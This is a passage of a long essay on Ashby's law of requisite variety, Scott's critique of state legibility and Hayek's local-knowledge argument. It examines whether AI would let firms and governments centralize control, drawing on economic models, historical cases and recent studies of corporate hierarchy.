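A ministry that insists on one yield can either add packages until it has 64, one for each kind of field, or reduce the kinds of field to 8. If it only sorts the 64 kinds into 8 categories on a form, yields will still vary and the ministry will no longer be able to see why. To reduce the kinds, it has to change the fields themselves, draining some and levelling others until only 8 kinds remain, and the farmers then have to deal with the ministry's shortage of packages.

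Delegating the choice to district offices doesn't raise the limit if every office must choose from the same 8 packages, because the table still has 8 columns. The offices can exceed the limit only if they may offer packages that the ministry doesn't have. Information also matters, because a controller can respond only to differences it can detect. If the ministry learns about its fields through a form with three yes-or-no questions, it can distinguish only 8 kinds, so having 64 packages would not help.

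### When the limit applies

The proof assumes that no response gives the same outcome in two different conditions, which is often untrue. If each package gave the same yield in four kinds of field, the minimum number of different yields would fall from 8 to 2, and if it gave the same yield in eight, a single yield might be possible. The ministry could also decide that anything between two and three tonnes is good enough. Ashby called lowering standards a "somewhat trivial solution", but governments often use it.

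Some disturbances need no specific response. Ashby contrasted a fencer, who has to read and parry every thrust, with a tortoise, whose shell makes many kinds of blows harmless. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* describes a bacterium that finds food and avoids poison with only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement. A flat-rate pension works similarly for a government. The pension office doesn't need to know that one person has to replace a boiler and another wants to visit a sister, because each can decide how to spend the money. A large system can therefore discard a lot of detail and control people very little, as long as it leaves them to handle that detail.

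Ashby also argued that the difficulty comes from the variety of disturbances, not from size itself. Variety usually grows with size because each extra part can be in a different state and meet its own problems. A post office handles billions of letters with a few procedures because, for its purposes, the letters hardly differ. Generality may therefore matter more than scale. A register used only to pay pensions can ignore almost everything about a person except age and address, but once hospitals, banks and the police use the same record, far more differences between people matter.

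The numbers in the example are invented. Nobody has counted the distinct conditions in a country, and Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, calls attempts to apply the law to institutions and nations arguably "more art than science". The law is still useful as a warning about what cannot work. Ashby applied it to dictators. By his measure, Hitler himself supplied only one man's worth of control over Germany, though people commonly call his control total. The rest had to come from officials and informers, or from frightening people into doing fewer things. Ashby admitted that only the future could test this statement.

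### What coordination costs

Yaneer Bar-Yam, an American physicist, extended Ashby's law to systems with many parts. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2019), in *An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications*, measure a system's complexity by the number of different things it can do, and an action's scale by the number of parts that must coordinate to perform it. This is a narrower sense of scale than the number of people a system serves. A crowd in a park can do far more things than a drilled regiment, but hardly any of them involve the whole crowd, whereas the regiment's soldiers all act together.

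They argue that a system with a fixed set of parts has to trade one kind of ability for the other. For example, eight school districts might each choose between two timetables, so each choice is worth one bit. The table shows the bits available at each scale, where scale is the minimum number of districts that a decision moves together.

| How the districts decide | Scale 1 | Scale 2 | Each scale from 3 to 8 | Total |
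|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each district alone | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| In four pairs | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| The ministry for all eight | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

Eight districts that each choose between two options can produce 256 different combinations, but no choice affects more than one district. A ministry that chooses for all of them can move the whole country, but it has only two combinations. Complexity summed across all scales is the same in both cases. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2022), in *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity*, call this the sum rule, and they construct a class of measures that satisfy both it and a multiscale version of Ashby's law. Under that law, a system can match its surroundings only if it has at least as much complexity as they do at every scale. Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee a match. Ten responses can be paired with ten conditions in 3,628,800 ways, and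 most of those will be wrong.

The rule limits small systems as well as large ones. A national education policy can't fit towns whose needs vary independently, but towns would also do badly if each set its own trade policy or tried separately to regulate a company that operates in all of them. In health care, a large organization is well suited to delivering vaccines, which means doing nearly the same thing for nearly everyone, but not to looking after a patient with four illnesses.

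This trade-off applies only when the parts and their abilities are fixed, so growth itself need not destroy local variety, though critics of scale sometimes assume it does. Growing systems usually add people and tools, and a factory that buys better machinery may make more kinds of goods and more copies of each. The harder limit is in a strict hierarchy, where decisions about the whole can be no more complex than the people at the top can manage. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam blame this limit for the failure of command economies, which Friedrich Hayek had earlier attributed to planners' inability to collect local knowledge.

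Giving up variety at the small scale isn't domination in itself. Requiring everyone in a country to drive on the same side of the road takes a choice away from every driver, but few would want it back. Whether such a loss matters depends on how much the choices mattered to the people who lost them and whether those people can object.

### Making the world fit the records

Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes governments that did to whole landscapes what the imaginary ministry did to its fields. His first example, which he summarized in *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), is the forestry that officials developed in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony to secure a steady income from timber. They marked out sample plots, sorted the trees into five sizes, estimated the wood in each and worked out how much they could cut every year. Their tables left out the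 leaves that villagers fed to animals, the fruit and nuts, the bark that people used for medicine and tanning, and nearly all the wildlife.

Until then, the foresters had simplified only their records. Now they cleared the underbrush and planted spruce or pine of a single age in straight rows, making the forest as simple as the table. Crews could manage it with a few rules. For nearly a century it gave high and steady yields, and other countries copied it. But the trees had been living on soil that the old forest had built up. Once they had used it, growth fell, and the uniform stands were far more vulnerable to storms and disease. Scott quotes a German forester who put the loss of production at 20 to 30 percent after two or three generations.

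Scott's account is a little too neat. He links the decline to the word *Waldsterben*, or forest death, which Germans used mainly in the 1980s for damage they blamed on air pollution. Foresters also did not abandon conifers. Spruce and pine still make up more than two fifths of Germany's forest, though drought and bark beetles have killed much of the spruce since 2018, which is roughly what one would expect if Scott is right.

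Land records can have the same effect on people. In many villages, one family had the right to plant a piece of land, another to graze animals there after the harvest, and a third to gather fallen wood. A cadastral map, which a state draws up to tax land, usually lists one owner for each plot. Once courts rely on the map, the family that only had grazing rights has no evidence to show a judge. Scott concluded that such a map helps to create the system of ownership it is supposed to describe.

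Tanzania's villages are his best example for the question of intent. President Julius Nyerere wanted scattered farmers to live together in *ujamaa* villages, where the government could provide schools, clinics and clean water. In 1968 he wrote that nobody could be forced into one. Few people moved, and in 1973 he made living in villages compulsory. Officials and soldiers moved at least five million people over the next few years and in some places burned their old houses. Officials often chose roadside sites that were convenient for them, and many farmers ended up a long walk from their fields, on unfamiliar soil. Food production fell sharply, though drought was partly to blame. Many people later drifted back. Nyerere's aims were about as good as a planner's can be, but they didn't prevent coercion once voluntary resettlement had failed.

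The political theorist Jacob Levy (2010), in *Letters Department*, thinks Scott differs most from Hayek in how his planners respond to what they can't know. They change society until they know enough to administer it, and they often succeed. The Soviet Union's collective farms fit this description. They were bad at growing food, but they made it much easier for the state to find grain and take it. A large system that lacks local knowledge may therefore still achieve what its government wants, since a government may care more about being able to take the harvest than about how big it is.

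### Scott's four conditions

Scott argued that simplification leads to a full-fledged disaster only when three other elements are also present. Simplification, which he described as the administrative ordering of nature and society, includes maps, registers and standard names, and it makes redesigning society possible. The second element is what he called high modernism, an excessive confidence that experts can redesign society scientifically, which makes people want to try. The other two are an authoritarian state that is willing to use force and a civil society too weak to resist, often because of war, revolution or colonial rule. These determine whether anyone can stop the attempt.

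If Scott is right, abstraction alone does not lead to domination, and the same records can serve opposite purposes. In 1941, under German occupation, Amsterdam's statistics office made a map on which each dot stood for ten Jews. Scott remarked that officials could in principle have used it to feed these people as easily as to deport them. Dutch officials had kept thorough population registers before the war for ordinary reasons, so the capacity predated its abuse.

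Denmark's experience suggests how much resistance can matter. The Germans had seized the Jewish community's records there too, but in 1943 a German diplomat leaked the date of the planned arrests, and Danes hid their neighbours and took more than 7,000 people to Sweden by boat. The comparison with the Netherlands is imperfect because Denmark was close to neutral Sweden, had a much smaller Jewish population, and had been under a milder occupation.

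The four elements may not be as separate as the list suggests. *Authoritarian High Modernism*, the book's third chapter, lists only three, because Scott treats the desire to put society in order as part of high modernism. Legibility may also weaken the civil society that is supposed to resist it. When Florence tried to register all its households for tax in 1427, a third of those in the city gave a second name, but only a tenth did in the countryside. Scott says the project failed largely because people dragged their feet. Such foot-dragging is harder when the state already knows people's names, addresses and employers. The claim that scale creates pressure toward control therefore has a real mechanism behind it, but that mechanism can't be very strong everywhere, since Sweden has given its residents personal numbers since 1947 and still has a lively civil society.

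The conditions can also hold for only part of a population. Scott notes that the United States imposed English-style surnames on Native Americans while it was issuing property deeds as part of an effort to take most of their land. Under an 1887 act, officials divided reservations into family plots and opened much of the remaining land to settlers. Many reformers who supported this believed that private farms would help Native Americans. Tribal land fell from about 138 million acres to about 48 million by 1934. The country held elections throughout, but most Native Americans could not vote for much of that time. Whether people can correct their records, refuse to comply or vote out the officials responsible is therefore a better test of domination than whether the state is authoritarian.

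### Grain in Chicago

Simplification can also do harm when no one uses force, though the harm is usually smaller. In 2026 the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published *AI as Social Technology*, an essay that compares AI models with markets and bureaucracies. All of them depend on abstractions, such as prices, census categories and grades of wheat, which the essay also calls "coarse-grainings". The essay recommends asking what each one throws away and who gains from that.

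*Nature's Metropolis* (1991), by the historian William Cronon, gives a good example. In the nineteenth century, Chicago's traders sorted grain into a few broad grades so that distant buyers could order it without inspecting it. This helped honest buyers and sellers. But each grade covered a range of quality, and the owners of the grain elevators, who bought and stored the crop, learned to exploit that range.

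Suppose, for example, that the top grade requires wheat that is at least 90 percent clean and the next grade at least 80. One farmer delivers 1,000 bushels at 96 percent and gets the top price, and another delivers 1,000 bushels at 85 percent and gets ten cents less per bushel. The elevator owner mixes the two and sells all 2,000 bushels, now 90.5 percent clean, as top grade. He makes an extra $100 without improving any wheat. The first farmer was paid nothing for the quality above 90 percent, which the owner used to bring the second farmer's wheat up to the top grade.

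Farmers felt robbed, but they found it hard to organize against a system that looked technical and was difficult to explain. Eventually, in 1871, Illinois put grain inspection in Chicago under state officials, and in 1877 the Supreme Court upheld the state's right to limit what elevators charged for storage. Farmers kept selling grain in bulk rather than by the sack, but the people who profited from the grading no longer controlled it. This remedy was available because farmers could vote and the state was stronger than the elevator owners.

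The grades created winners and losers, but they did not control most of the farmers' lives, so they fall well short of total control. A model that judges people for many purposes at once could come closer. Statistical models gain accuracy in common cases by making more errors in rare ones, and the Knight essay notes that they may not indicate which cases are rare. Someone with an unusual life could then get bad decisions from a bank, an employer and a welfare office for the same reason, even though no one like the elevator owners would be to blame.

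People also adapt to categories without being ordered to. *Seeing Like a Data Structure*, a Belfer Center essay that applies Scott's argument to software, mentions a New York restaurant named Thai Food Near Me because that is what people type into a search engine. Some scholars call the wider pattern high-tech modernism. It is much milder than violent coercion such as burning down people's houses, and the essay also acknowledges that the age of systems was largely an improvement on what came before.

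### Being invisible to the state

In *Perhaps. And Sometimes*, a reply to Scott in Cato Unbound, the economist Brad DeLong raised a more basic objection by asking who benefits when a state can't see into the countryside. In 542 the Emperor Justinian complained that great landowners were hiring away soldiers he had trained and paid for, and using them as private enforcers. One such landowner was Flavius Apion. His tenant Anoup, whose cattle had died and who had fallen into debt, wrote to him begging for mercy. Anoup was legally free but called himself a slave and Apion his lord.

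Justinian could not see this clearly enough to stop it, and Apion had also been his chief official in the eastern provinces. The emperor's ignorance does not seem to have freed Anoup. DeLong concluded that local knowledge and arrangements "perhaps" and "sometimes" protect people from a blundering state. He granted that a state that can see society clearly may still terrorize it.

This is a strong objection. Anoup's landlord had power over his home, his living and his safety, and Anoup had nowhere to appeal, which comes close to total control at a very small scale. His case doesn't show that legibility would have saved him, since the order Justinian wanted still included slavery. But a critic of large systems has to compare them with the local powers they replace, and Scott sometimes seems to leave landlords, moneylenders and violent husbands out of his account of village life.

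### What people gain from being counted

Legibility also helps people directly. Scott's own example is a road between two Connecticut towns. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, and several nearby towns have a Durham Road too. These names work very well until an injured person has to tell an ambulance where to go. On state maps the road is Route 77. The economist Donald Boudreaux added, in Cato Unbound's *Promiscuous, Productive Ideas* (2010), that standard names let far more people coordinate their plans, especially in trade. Scott also compares a legible society to a modern beehive, which lets the keeper take honey easily. That comparison slightly weakens his case, because harvesting from the old straw hives often destroyed the colony.

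Public health depends on discarding detail. Scott acknowledged that the US Centers for Disease Control's network of hospitals identified AIDS and Legionnaires' disease because it collected standard reports from many places, while a single doctor would have seen only a few strange cases. Rights often depend on records too. A girl without a birth certificate can have trouble proving that she is too young to marry, and UNICEF estimated in 2024 that about 150 million children under five had unregistered births.

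People can also use the categories against the powerful. Since 1990, American mortgage lenders have had to report the race of their applicants. Alicia Munnell and colleagues (1996) combined these reports for Boston with more details about the applicants, and found that lenders were about 8 percentage points more likely to refuse black and Hispanic applicants than white applicants with similar finances. "Black" and "Hispanic" are crude categories that discard nearly everything about a person, but without them nobody could have measured the discrimination. France restricts the collection of these statistics, partly because of how officials used them during the German occupation, and researchers there find discrimination harder to document. Both countries have a reasonable case, and which risk is greater probably depends on how much a country trusts its future governments.

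### The cases Scott chose

Scott's book is subtitled *How Certain Schemes to Improve the Human Condition Have Failed*, and he chose cases of failure. These cases can show how such schemes fail, but not how often they fail or whether the same four elements are also present when schemes succeed.

Singapore had something like all four of Scott's elements. From 1960 the government cleared villages and slums and moved people into standard blocks of flats, using compulsory purchase of land and great confidence in planning. One party held every seat in parliament from 1968 to 1981, and the government had detained opponents without trial and brought the unions under its influence. By the mid-1980s about four fifths of the population lived in public flats, and few people would call the result a disaster, though residents had little chance to refuse it. This doesn't contradict Scott, who claimed only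 that the four elements were necessary for disaster. But it does mean that they are a weaker guide to what will happen than his cases suggest. Singapore also shows that a scheme can succeed on its own terms and still leave the people in it with little say, whereas in Scott's examples failure and lack of say tend to occur together.

During China's Great Leap Forward, provincial officials exaggerated the harvest, the central government took grain on the basis of their figures, and according to the Knight essay over 30 million people starved. The economists Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen argued in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989) that India's free press and opposition parties would have made such a famine politically impossible there, which supports Scott's emphasis on civil society. But they also noted that China had done much better than India at reducing ordinary deaths from disease and undernourishment.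 By their estimate, India's higher death rate caused more extra deaths every eight years or so than China's famine had. The same political system that kept false harvest figures from being corrected was also good at providing vaccination and basic health care, which a study of disasters alone would have missed.

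## Does AI remove the limit that local knowledge sets on central control?

The officials who exaggerated China's harvests got away with it because the central government had no better way to check the crops. A government with satellite pictures and software that reads every local report might depend on such officials much less. The classic argument that a centre can never know enough comes from the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek, who was writing about planned economies.

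### What a planner cannot be told

Hayek had joined a debate about whether a state could run an economy from the centre. Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that it couldn't, because without private owners buying and selling machines and land there would be no real prices to calculate with. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner answered in the 1930s that a planning board could set the prices itself. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek granted that a planner who knew every preference and resource would face only a problem of logic. But nobody has those facts in one place, and he thought nobody ever could.

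By local knowledge, Hayek meant knowing that a machine is standing idle or that a steamer is about to leave half empty, as opposed to scientific knowledge, which a panel of experts might collect well enough. Such facts go out of date quickly. They are also lost in statistics, which have to lump together things that differ in place and quality, and those differences may be what matters. Prices get around this problem. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of people use less of it without knowing why.

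Hayek's argument about local knowledge, which economists usually read as being about efficiency, is also about control. He wrote that people's special knowledge is of use only if the decisions that depend on it are left to them or made with their active cooperation. So a planner who wants to use that knowledge has to give up some control, and the people who have it can bargain or withhold it. Soviet factory managers hid spare capacity from the planners because a good year meant a higher target the next year. They also employed fixers who swapped supplies between factories outside the plan.

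However, the limit protects people only when the ruler needs their willing cooperation. In a 2023 column in Diplomatic Courier, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu argued that the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s was not a failure to compute the right allocation, because Stalin had enough information and used it to extract grain. Historians disagree about how much Stalin knew, since official estimates of the 1932 harvest were too high, but any gaps in his knowledge did not stop him from taking the grain.

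Local knowledge therefore protects people poorly against violence but better against detailed direction. If AI removes that protection, the people with most to lose are those who run a shop, a ward or a workshop with some independence because nobody above them knows enough to run it for them.

### Headquarters and two cafés

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) examines when central ownership beats local ownership and how AI would change the answer. It builds on the property rights theory of the firm, which Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed. Contracts can't cover everything that might happen, and the owner of an asset decides whatever the contract leaves out. Because owners can also take the asset elsewhere, they can bargain for a larger share of the proceeds, which gives them more reason to put in effort beforehand.

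The model has a headquarters and two local managers, each with one asset, such as a café. The parties first agree on who owns the cafés. Then each puts in effort that no contract can specify. A manager might learn what her neighbourhood likes to eat, while headquarters invests in its own skills and systems. Finally they produce and divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds when it joins, taken over all six orders in which the three could join.

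A manager can do business with headquarters but not directly with the other manager. The three can join the group in six possible orders. The manager joins last in two of them, so that case has a weight of 1/3. She joins second, just after headquarters, in one, which has a weight of 1/6. In the other three, with a combined weight of 1/2, she joins before headquarters and adds only what she could earn alone.

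Two numbers describe the business:

- λ, the coordination gain, is how many times more a party's effort is worth when both cafés are directed together than when there is only one. It is at least 1.
- α, local autonomy, is the share of her effort's value that a manager who owns her café could get without headquarters. It lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose an extra week spent learning local tastes is worth $600 to a business made up of the manager, her one café and headquarters. Her expected return depends on who owns the cafés. The 1/3 term is the same either way, so it drops out of the comparison.

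If headquarters owns both cafés, she gets 1/6 × λ × $600, or $100λ. She gets nothing in the orderings where headquarters is absent, because she has no café. If she owns her own café, she gets 1/6 × $600 plus 1/2 × α × $600, or $100 + $300α. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when $100λ > $100 + $300α, or λ > 1 + 3α.

With α = 0.2, owning the café brings her $160, so the threshold for λ is 1.6. With α = 0.5, it brings her $250, so the threshold is 2.5. If directing the cafés together doubles the value of effort, central ownership returns $200, which is more than $160 but less than $250.

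Headquarters always has at least as much incentive when it owns the cafés, so central ownership produces more in total whenever λ exceeds 1 + 3α. It could also produce more when λ is lower, such as with λ = 2 and α = 0.5, if headquarters' effort mattered much more than the managers' effort.

To represent Hayek's argument, the model treats each manager's local knowledge as a second asset, without which her café is worthless. Suppose first that nobody can transfer this knowledge. When headquarters deals with one manager, owning the other café adds nothing, because the other manager and her knowledge are missing. The coordination gain therefore no longer affects the comparison, and the manager's return under central ownership falls to $100. Under local ownership she still gets $100 + $300α, and headquarters' incentive is the same under both arrangements. Local ownership is therefore better however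 large λ is, as long as she can earn something alone.

Hayek worried that a distant planner would decide badly for lack of knowledge. The result here is slightly different. In the model nobody decides badly, and local ownership does better because it gives managers a reason to do things like learn about the neighbourhood.

### How AI changes the result

First, AI could change the result by making local knowledge transferable. A system can read old records, learn a skill from recordings of experts, or find patterns that no person had noticed. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer-support workers who were given an AI assistant trained on earlier conversations. The workers resolved about 15 percent more problems an hour, and the gains went mostly to the less experienced. The assistant seems to have passed on habits of the best workers that nobody had written down.

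Once headquarters can acquire the manager's knowledge along with her café, the two behave as one asset and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again. Hayek's shopkeeper had an advantage because he knew his regulars. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest that a retailer with detailed sales data and good software could know as much from a distance, including a customer's preference for peppermint ice cream.

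The second way is processing capacity. Even if every fact could travel, somebody would have to consider them all together. One estimate puts conscious reasoning at only 60 bits a second, so the boss of a large chain has much the same problem as Ashby's general. To represent this, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig extend the model to N similar managers and a headquarters that can process only K of their assets. Central ownership is then sure to win if

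λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

For a chain of 100 cafés with α = 0.2 and a headquarters that can process 20 of them, λ has to exceed about 6. If AI lets it process all 100, λ only has to exceed about 1.2. The exact figures deserve little weight because the model assumes that coordination multiplies the value of effort by the same factor whether headquarters directs two cafés or a hundred, which the paper calls a strong assumption.

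The model doesn't imply that the managers are better off. It finds the ownership arrangement that produces the most in total and assumes that the parties choose it together, but real managers seldom get a vote on reorganization. A manager who no longer owns her café has also lost the income she could fall back on if negotiations failed. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig worry that people in this position would have less bargaining power and less reason to acquire skills, and that concentrated economic power could become political power through lobbying and control over what people read.

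### What could keep decisions local

Their paper also lists forces that work against centralization. Some knowledge is hard to record, such as what a nurse notices in a patient's face. AI systems do worse in rare situations, where there is little data to learn from. Distance can make central control too slow, as it would be for a rover on Mars run from Earth or a trading program run from another city. The law can block mergers or require a human judge, and people may prefer a human in some jobs. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the technical exceptions to cover less and less of the economy as AI improves. This more or less follows from their premise of AI that can do all the cognitive work people do.

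In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published reply, the University of Toronto economist Avi Goldfarb doubted that AI pushes toward central control. He pointed out that a good deal of unwritten knowledge is at headquarters. A café chain's head office knows about marketing and supply chains, while much of what the local manager does is already in the franchise manual. If AI makes expertise easy to copy, a café owner could get forecasting and stock control without joining a chain. Goldfarb cited an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which individuals using AI matched teams without it on an innovation task. Online sales platforms already let small sellers use sophisticated tools while making their own business decisions.

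The model can accommodate this objection, because α rises if AI helps a manager do more on her own. A rise from 0.2 to 0.5 lifts the threshold from 1.6 to 2.5. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that headquarters' knowledge could flow outward, but they think centralization still wins where λ is high and α is low. Goldfarb argues that α may not stay low. The disagreement is about whether AI raises the value of joint direction faster than it raises what people can do alone, and theory can't settle that.

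Goldfarb's case also depends on access. He expects AI to spread quickly, as personal computers and the internet did, and notes that 40 percent of American adults under 65 used generative AI by late 2024. But people can use a tool without controlling it. The customer-support workers became more capable, but the company had the recordings and could decide how to use them. Small sellers can choose what to sell, but the platform sets the fees and rules. Goldfarb himself says the future of decentralization depends on competition among AI developers and on regulation that permits open models. He also warns that wide access to these capabilities would help people who want to carry out cyberattacks or build weapons.

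### What has happened in firms so far

The best examples of local managers losing discretion are older than modern AI. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, the co-founder, said that the manager's job was to carry out the plan, "not to plan". Walmart connected its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central staff came to decide what each shop stocked and how much.

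Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that the four largest American retailers had less than 15 percent of sales in the 1970s and have over 40 percent today. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter by 2017. Firms that invest heavily in information technology also tend to grow larger, mainly in sales rather than staff.

Both trends are real, but market share is weak evidence of who makes the decisions inside a shop, and retail chains grew for many reasons, including cheap imports and private equity firms buying small competitors. Concentration can also rise nationally while a particular town gains more choice. Esteban Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues (2021) found that in many American industries national concentration had risen while local concentration had fallen, partly because big chains open branches in places that had few shops,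 though other researchers dispute this for retail. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call their evidence consistent with the theory, and leave it to future research to test whether firms that adopt AI centralize decisions.

The closest thing to such a test comes from factories. According to the Kenan Institute's *Increased use of predictive analytics is re-shaping the factory floor*, Eva Labro, Mark Lang and Jim Omartian used Census data from 2010 and 2015 on more than 25,000 American plants to study predictive analytics, the use of statistics to forecast things like demand or machine failures. *Predictive Analytics and Organizational Architecture*, a 2019 Census Bureau working paper on the same subject, found that headquarters tended to choose which data a plant collected, and that this was associated with less delegation of decisions. More of the plant's employees also knew their numerical targets.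 These findings fit what Brynjolfsson and Hitzig would predict, although firms that were already centralizing may have been more likely to buy the software.

Other technologies seem to have done the opposite. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* studied shared software for tracking tasks. After firms adopted it, the proportion of managers on their staff fell by 3.2 percent, and their job advertisements for non-managers put more emphasis on working in decentralized settings. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2014) found that information technology tended to decentralize firms, since a plant manager with a good database can solve problems without asking superiors, while communication technology tended to centralize them, since it made asking easier. This may help explain the difference, because AI does the work of both technologies.

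Several studies have found that firms that adopt AI become flatter. *Corporate Hierarchy* (Ewens and Giroud, 2025) reconstructed the reporting structure of 3,454 American public companies from the online résumés of 18.1 million employees. The average company had six layers, and companies cut layers after adopting AI. *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition* (Tania Babina and colleagues) found that companies investing in AI came to employ relatively more junior workers and fewer middle and senior managers. *Skill Deprioritization* looked at hiring in the year after generative AI arrived. Demand fell for skills in monitoring others, handling exceptions and dividing up work, but held steadier for skills in allocating tasks and resolving conflicts. *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* (Goldman, June 2026) reported a survey by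 the consultancy Korn Ferry in which about 41 percent of employees said their company had cut management layers the year before. The survey can't show how many of these cuts were caused by AI.

Counting layers of management can't tell us whether AI has increased or reduced local discretion. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) proves that a firm which loses a layer and keeps the same capacity has to give its remaining managers more people to supervise. With eight subordinates per manager, four layers can direct 4,096 front-line workers (8⁴). Three layers need sixteen subordinates per manager to direct the same number (16³). The decisions that the removed layer used to make may pass down to the workers, up to the remaining bosses, or into the software. Julie Wulf, who studied large American companies that flattened in the decades before generative AI, found that chief executives had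 often become more involved in the business below them. The factory study is better evidence about local discretion than the newer studies.

Flattening may also have a limit. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, models a manager whose subordinates each take up some of her time. If each takes a tenth, she can supervise ten people. AI reduces the routine part, but some consequential decisions still need her, such as whether a newspaper should run a contested story. If those take a fiftieth of her time per subordinate, she can never supervise more than fifty people, however good the AI gets. If they take none, there is no limit. Farach assumed this minimum rather than measuring it, so the model illustrates the effect of a limit but isn't evidence that firms have one.

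### What a better calculator cannot settle

In a Knight First Amendment Institute essay on AI as a social technology, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue that government would not reduce to calculation even if headquarters could see and process everything. They accept that language models ease Hayek's problem of getting local knowledge to the center. A file in a Nebraska field office may turn out to matter when combined with statistics from Florida, and a model can find the connection once both are machine-readable. But they reject the idea that a leader could replace officials with AI agents and have every order carried out exactly. Dean Ball, later the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, wrote in 2025 that managers would be able to say "jump" and thousands or millions of agents would ask how high.

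Their main objection is that public agencies have several goals with no common measure, and "you can't optimize a trade-off," as the computer scientist Ben Recht put it. During the Depression, the American Work Projects Administration had to help the unemployed immediately and stimulate the economy. One project might employ a thousand people this winter clearing paths, and another might employ three hundred for two years building a dam. No computer can determine which is better until somebody decides how much a job this winter is worth compared with a dam later.

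This is a good argument against the idea that AI would make government neutral, but a weaker one against the idea that AI can strengthen central control. A ruler can impose his own trade-off, correct or not, and have software apply it everywhere. Farrell and Shalizi's best answer is that officials at every level meet these conflicts, often in cases nobody foresaw, and work out what the goals mean as they go. The ruler can't state his preferences about those unforeseen cases in advance.

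A language model could guess it for him, however. In the essay's example, an official asks how China's "dual circulation" strategy, a slogan about domestic and foreign trade, applies to ball bearings. The model gives a plausible, detailed answer, but nobody at the top has ever considered ball bearings or decided anything about them. The answer may also change with the wording of the question, so an official with an agenda can keep rewording it until he gets the answer he wants.

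Subordinates would also manipulate what the centre measures. China's leaders have judged provincial officials partly by economic growth, and the officials learned to adjust the statistics. If the leaders instead asked an AI system to assess officials from documents, the officials could tell their staff what to write in them. Farrell and Shalizi don't claim to know whether the centre or its subordinates would win. AI might well help the centre, since satellite images make it harder to lie about a harvest. It would help less with things the centre learns about mainly through documents, such as whether a school is well run.

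Their last objection concerns how coordination happens. Charles Lindblom, an American political scientist, argued in 1965 that central direction is only the visible part of coordination, and that a great deal of it comes from people adjusting to one another. The Soviet fixers did this illegally, and departments everywhere do it by telephone. Branches of the American armed forces use the same words differently, which can cause serious failures when they work together. AI can help because language models are good at translating between them. But some of these differences reflect real differences in how the branches operate, and a smooth translation could hide those until an operation goes wrong.

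How much this matters probably depends on the organization. Mrs. Fields had one main goal and a few products, and could quickly see whether customers bought its cookies, so its managers rarely had to choose between conflicting goals. A child protection office has to weigh a child's safety against keeping a family together, and often can't tell for years whether it chose well. If Farrell and Shalizi are right, AI should centralize shops, warehouses and delivery firms much further than it centralizes such offices. A government could still centralize a child protection office by pretending that it has only one goal, such as closing cases quickly.

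Farrell and Shalizi make what they call a hesitant bet that bureaucracies using language models will be less controllable than critics fear and supporters hope. This is only partly reassuring, because if nobody can say why a system refused someone a benefit, the minister has lost some control but the applicant hasn't gained any. Their essay cites Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein, who pointed out that a human official who meets a strange case may rethink what the policy means, whereas an algorithm applies the boundary it has already learned, sometimes with great confidence. If the bet is right, rulers will be less able to command through the system, but the system may constrain people more, with nobody in a position to change it.

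### Who owns the centre

Acemoglu's column raises two further doubts about using AI to plan an economy. The first is that Hayek was concerned with creating information as well as collecting it. People often find out what they want only when somebody offers it at a price, and a shopkeeper learns whether a new line will sell by stocking it. A planner with perfect records of last year's sales would not have that information, because it wouldn't exist yet. AI systems could run such experiments, as online retailers already do with prices and page designs, but they could only test options that a person or program had thought of.

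The second is that markets may no longer keep information dispersed. Hayek described monopoly as a halfway house between central planning and competition, and Acemoglu fears that AI is leading there. He thinks that large language models may inherently require a high degree of centralization, and that control of data makes it hard for new companies to enter the industry. His examples in 2023 were Google and Microsoft. He granted that a company's control of information is not the same as the Chinese Communist Party's, but argued that even apparently harmless centralization does harm, and that how much depends on who ends up in charge. He thinks governments may have to regulate to keep decisions dispersed, which reverses the usual lesson of Hayek's work. The field has more competitors now than when he wrote, which makes a single private planner less likely, but his worry remains that a large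 share of humanity could end up getting its information from the same model.

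## Does a general-purpose system have to make things uniform?

If a large share of humanity comes to rely on the same few models, people may start to think and write alike. Critics of large systems tend to assume this will happen, since systems that serve everyone have usually treated everyone much the same.

### Why general rules produce sameness

A rule that covers many cases keeps only what they have in common, and the more cases it covers, the less they tend to have in common. For example, a doctor who has treated a man for years may know his weight, that his kidneys are weak, and that he forgets his evening tablets unless his daughter is visiting. A national guideline on his medication can use the first two facts, because any clinic can measure them, but it can't use the third.

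Committees write such rules because their attention is limited. A person with a new project to promote faces the same problem. She can send one email to 500 people in a minute or spend weeks writing to each of them, and the single email has to leave out anything that would interest only one reader. She sends everyone the same message because she has too few hours, much as Ashby's controller has too few responses, and not because it is logically necessary. If attention became plentiful, she could write to all 500 people and still tailor each message to its reader.

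### Live Theory

Sahil, an AI safety researcher who publishes under his first name, thinks this is about to happen. In a series of online posts about what he calls Live Theory, he describes context-independence as "subtly tyrannical". He argues that a theory or form that stays the same everywhere excludes whatever its makers left out, and that adding adjustable settings doesn't change its frame.

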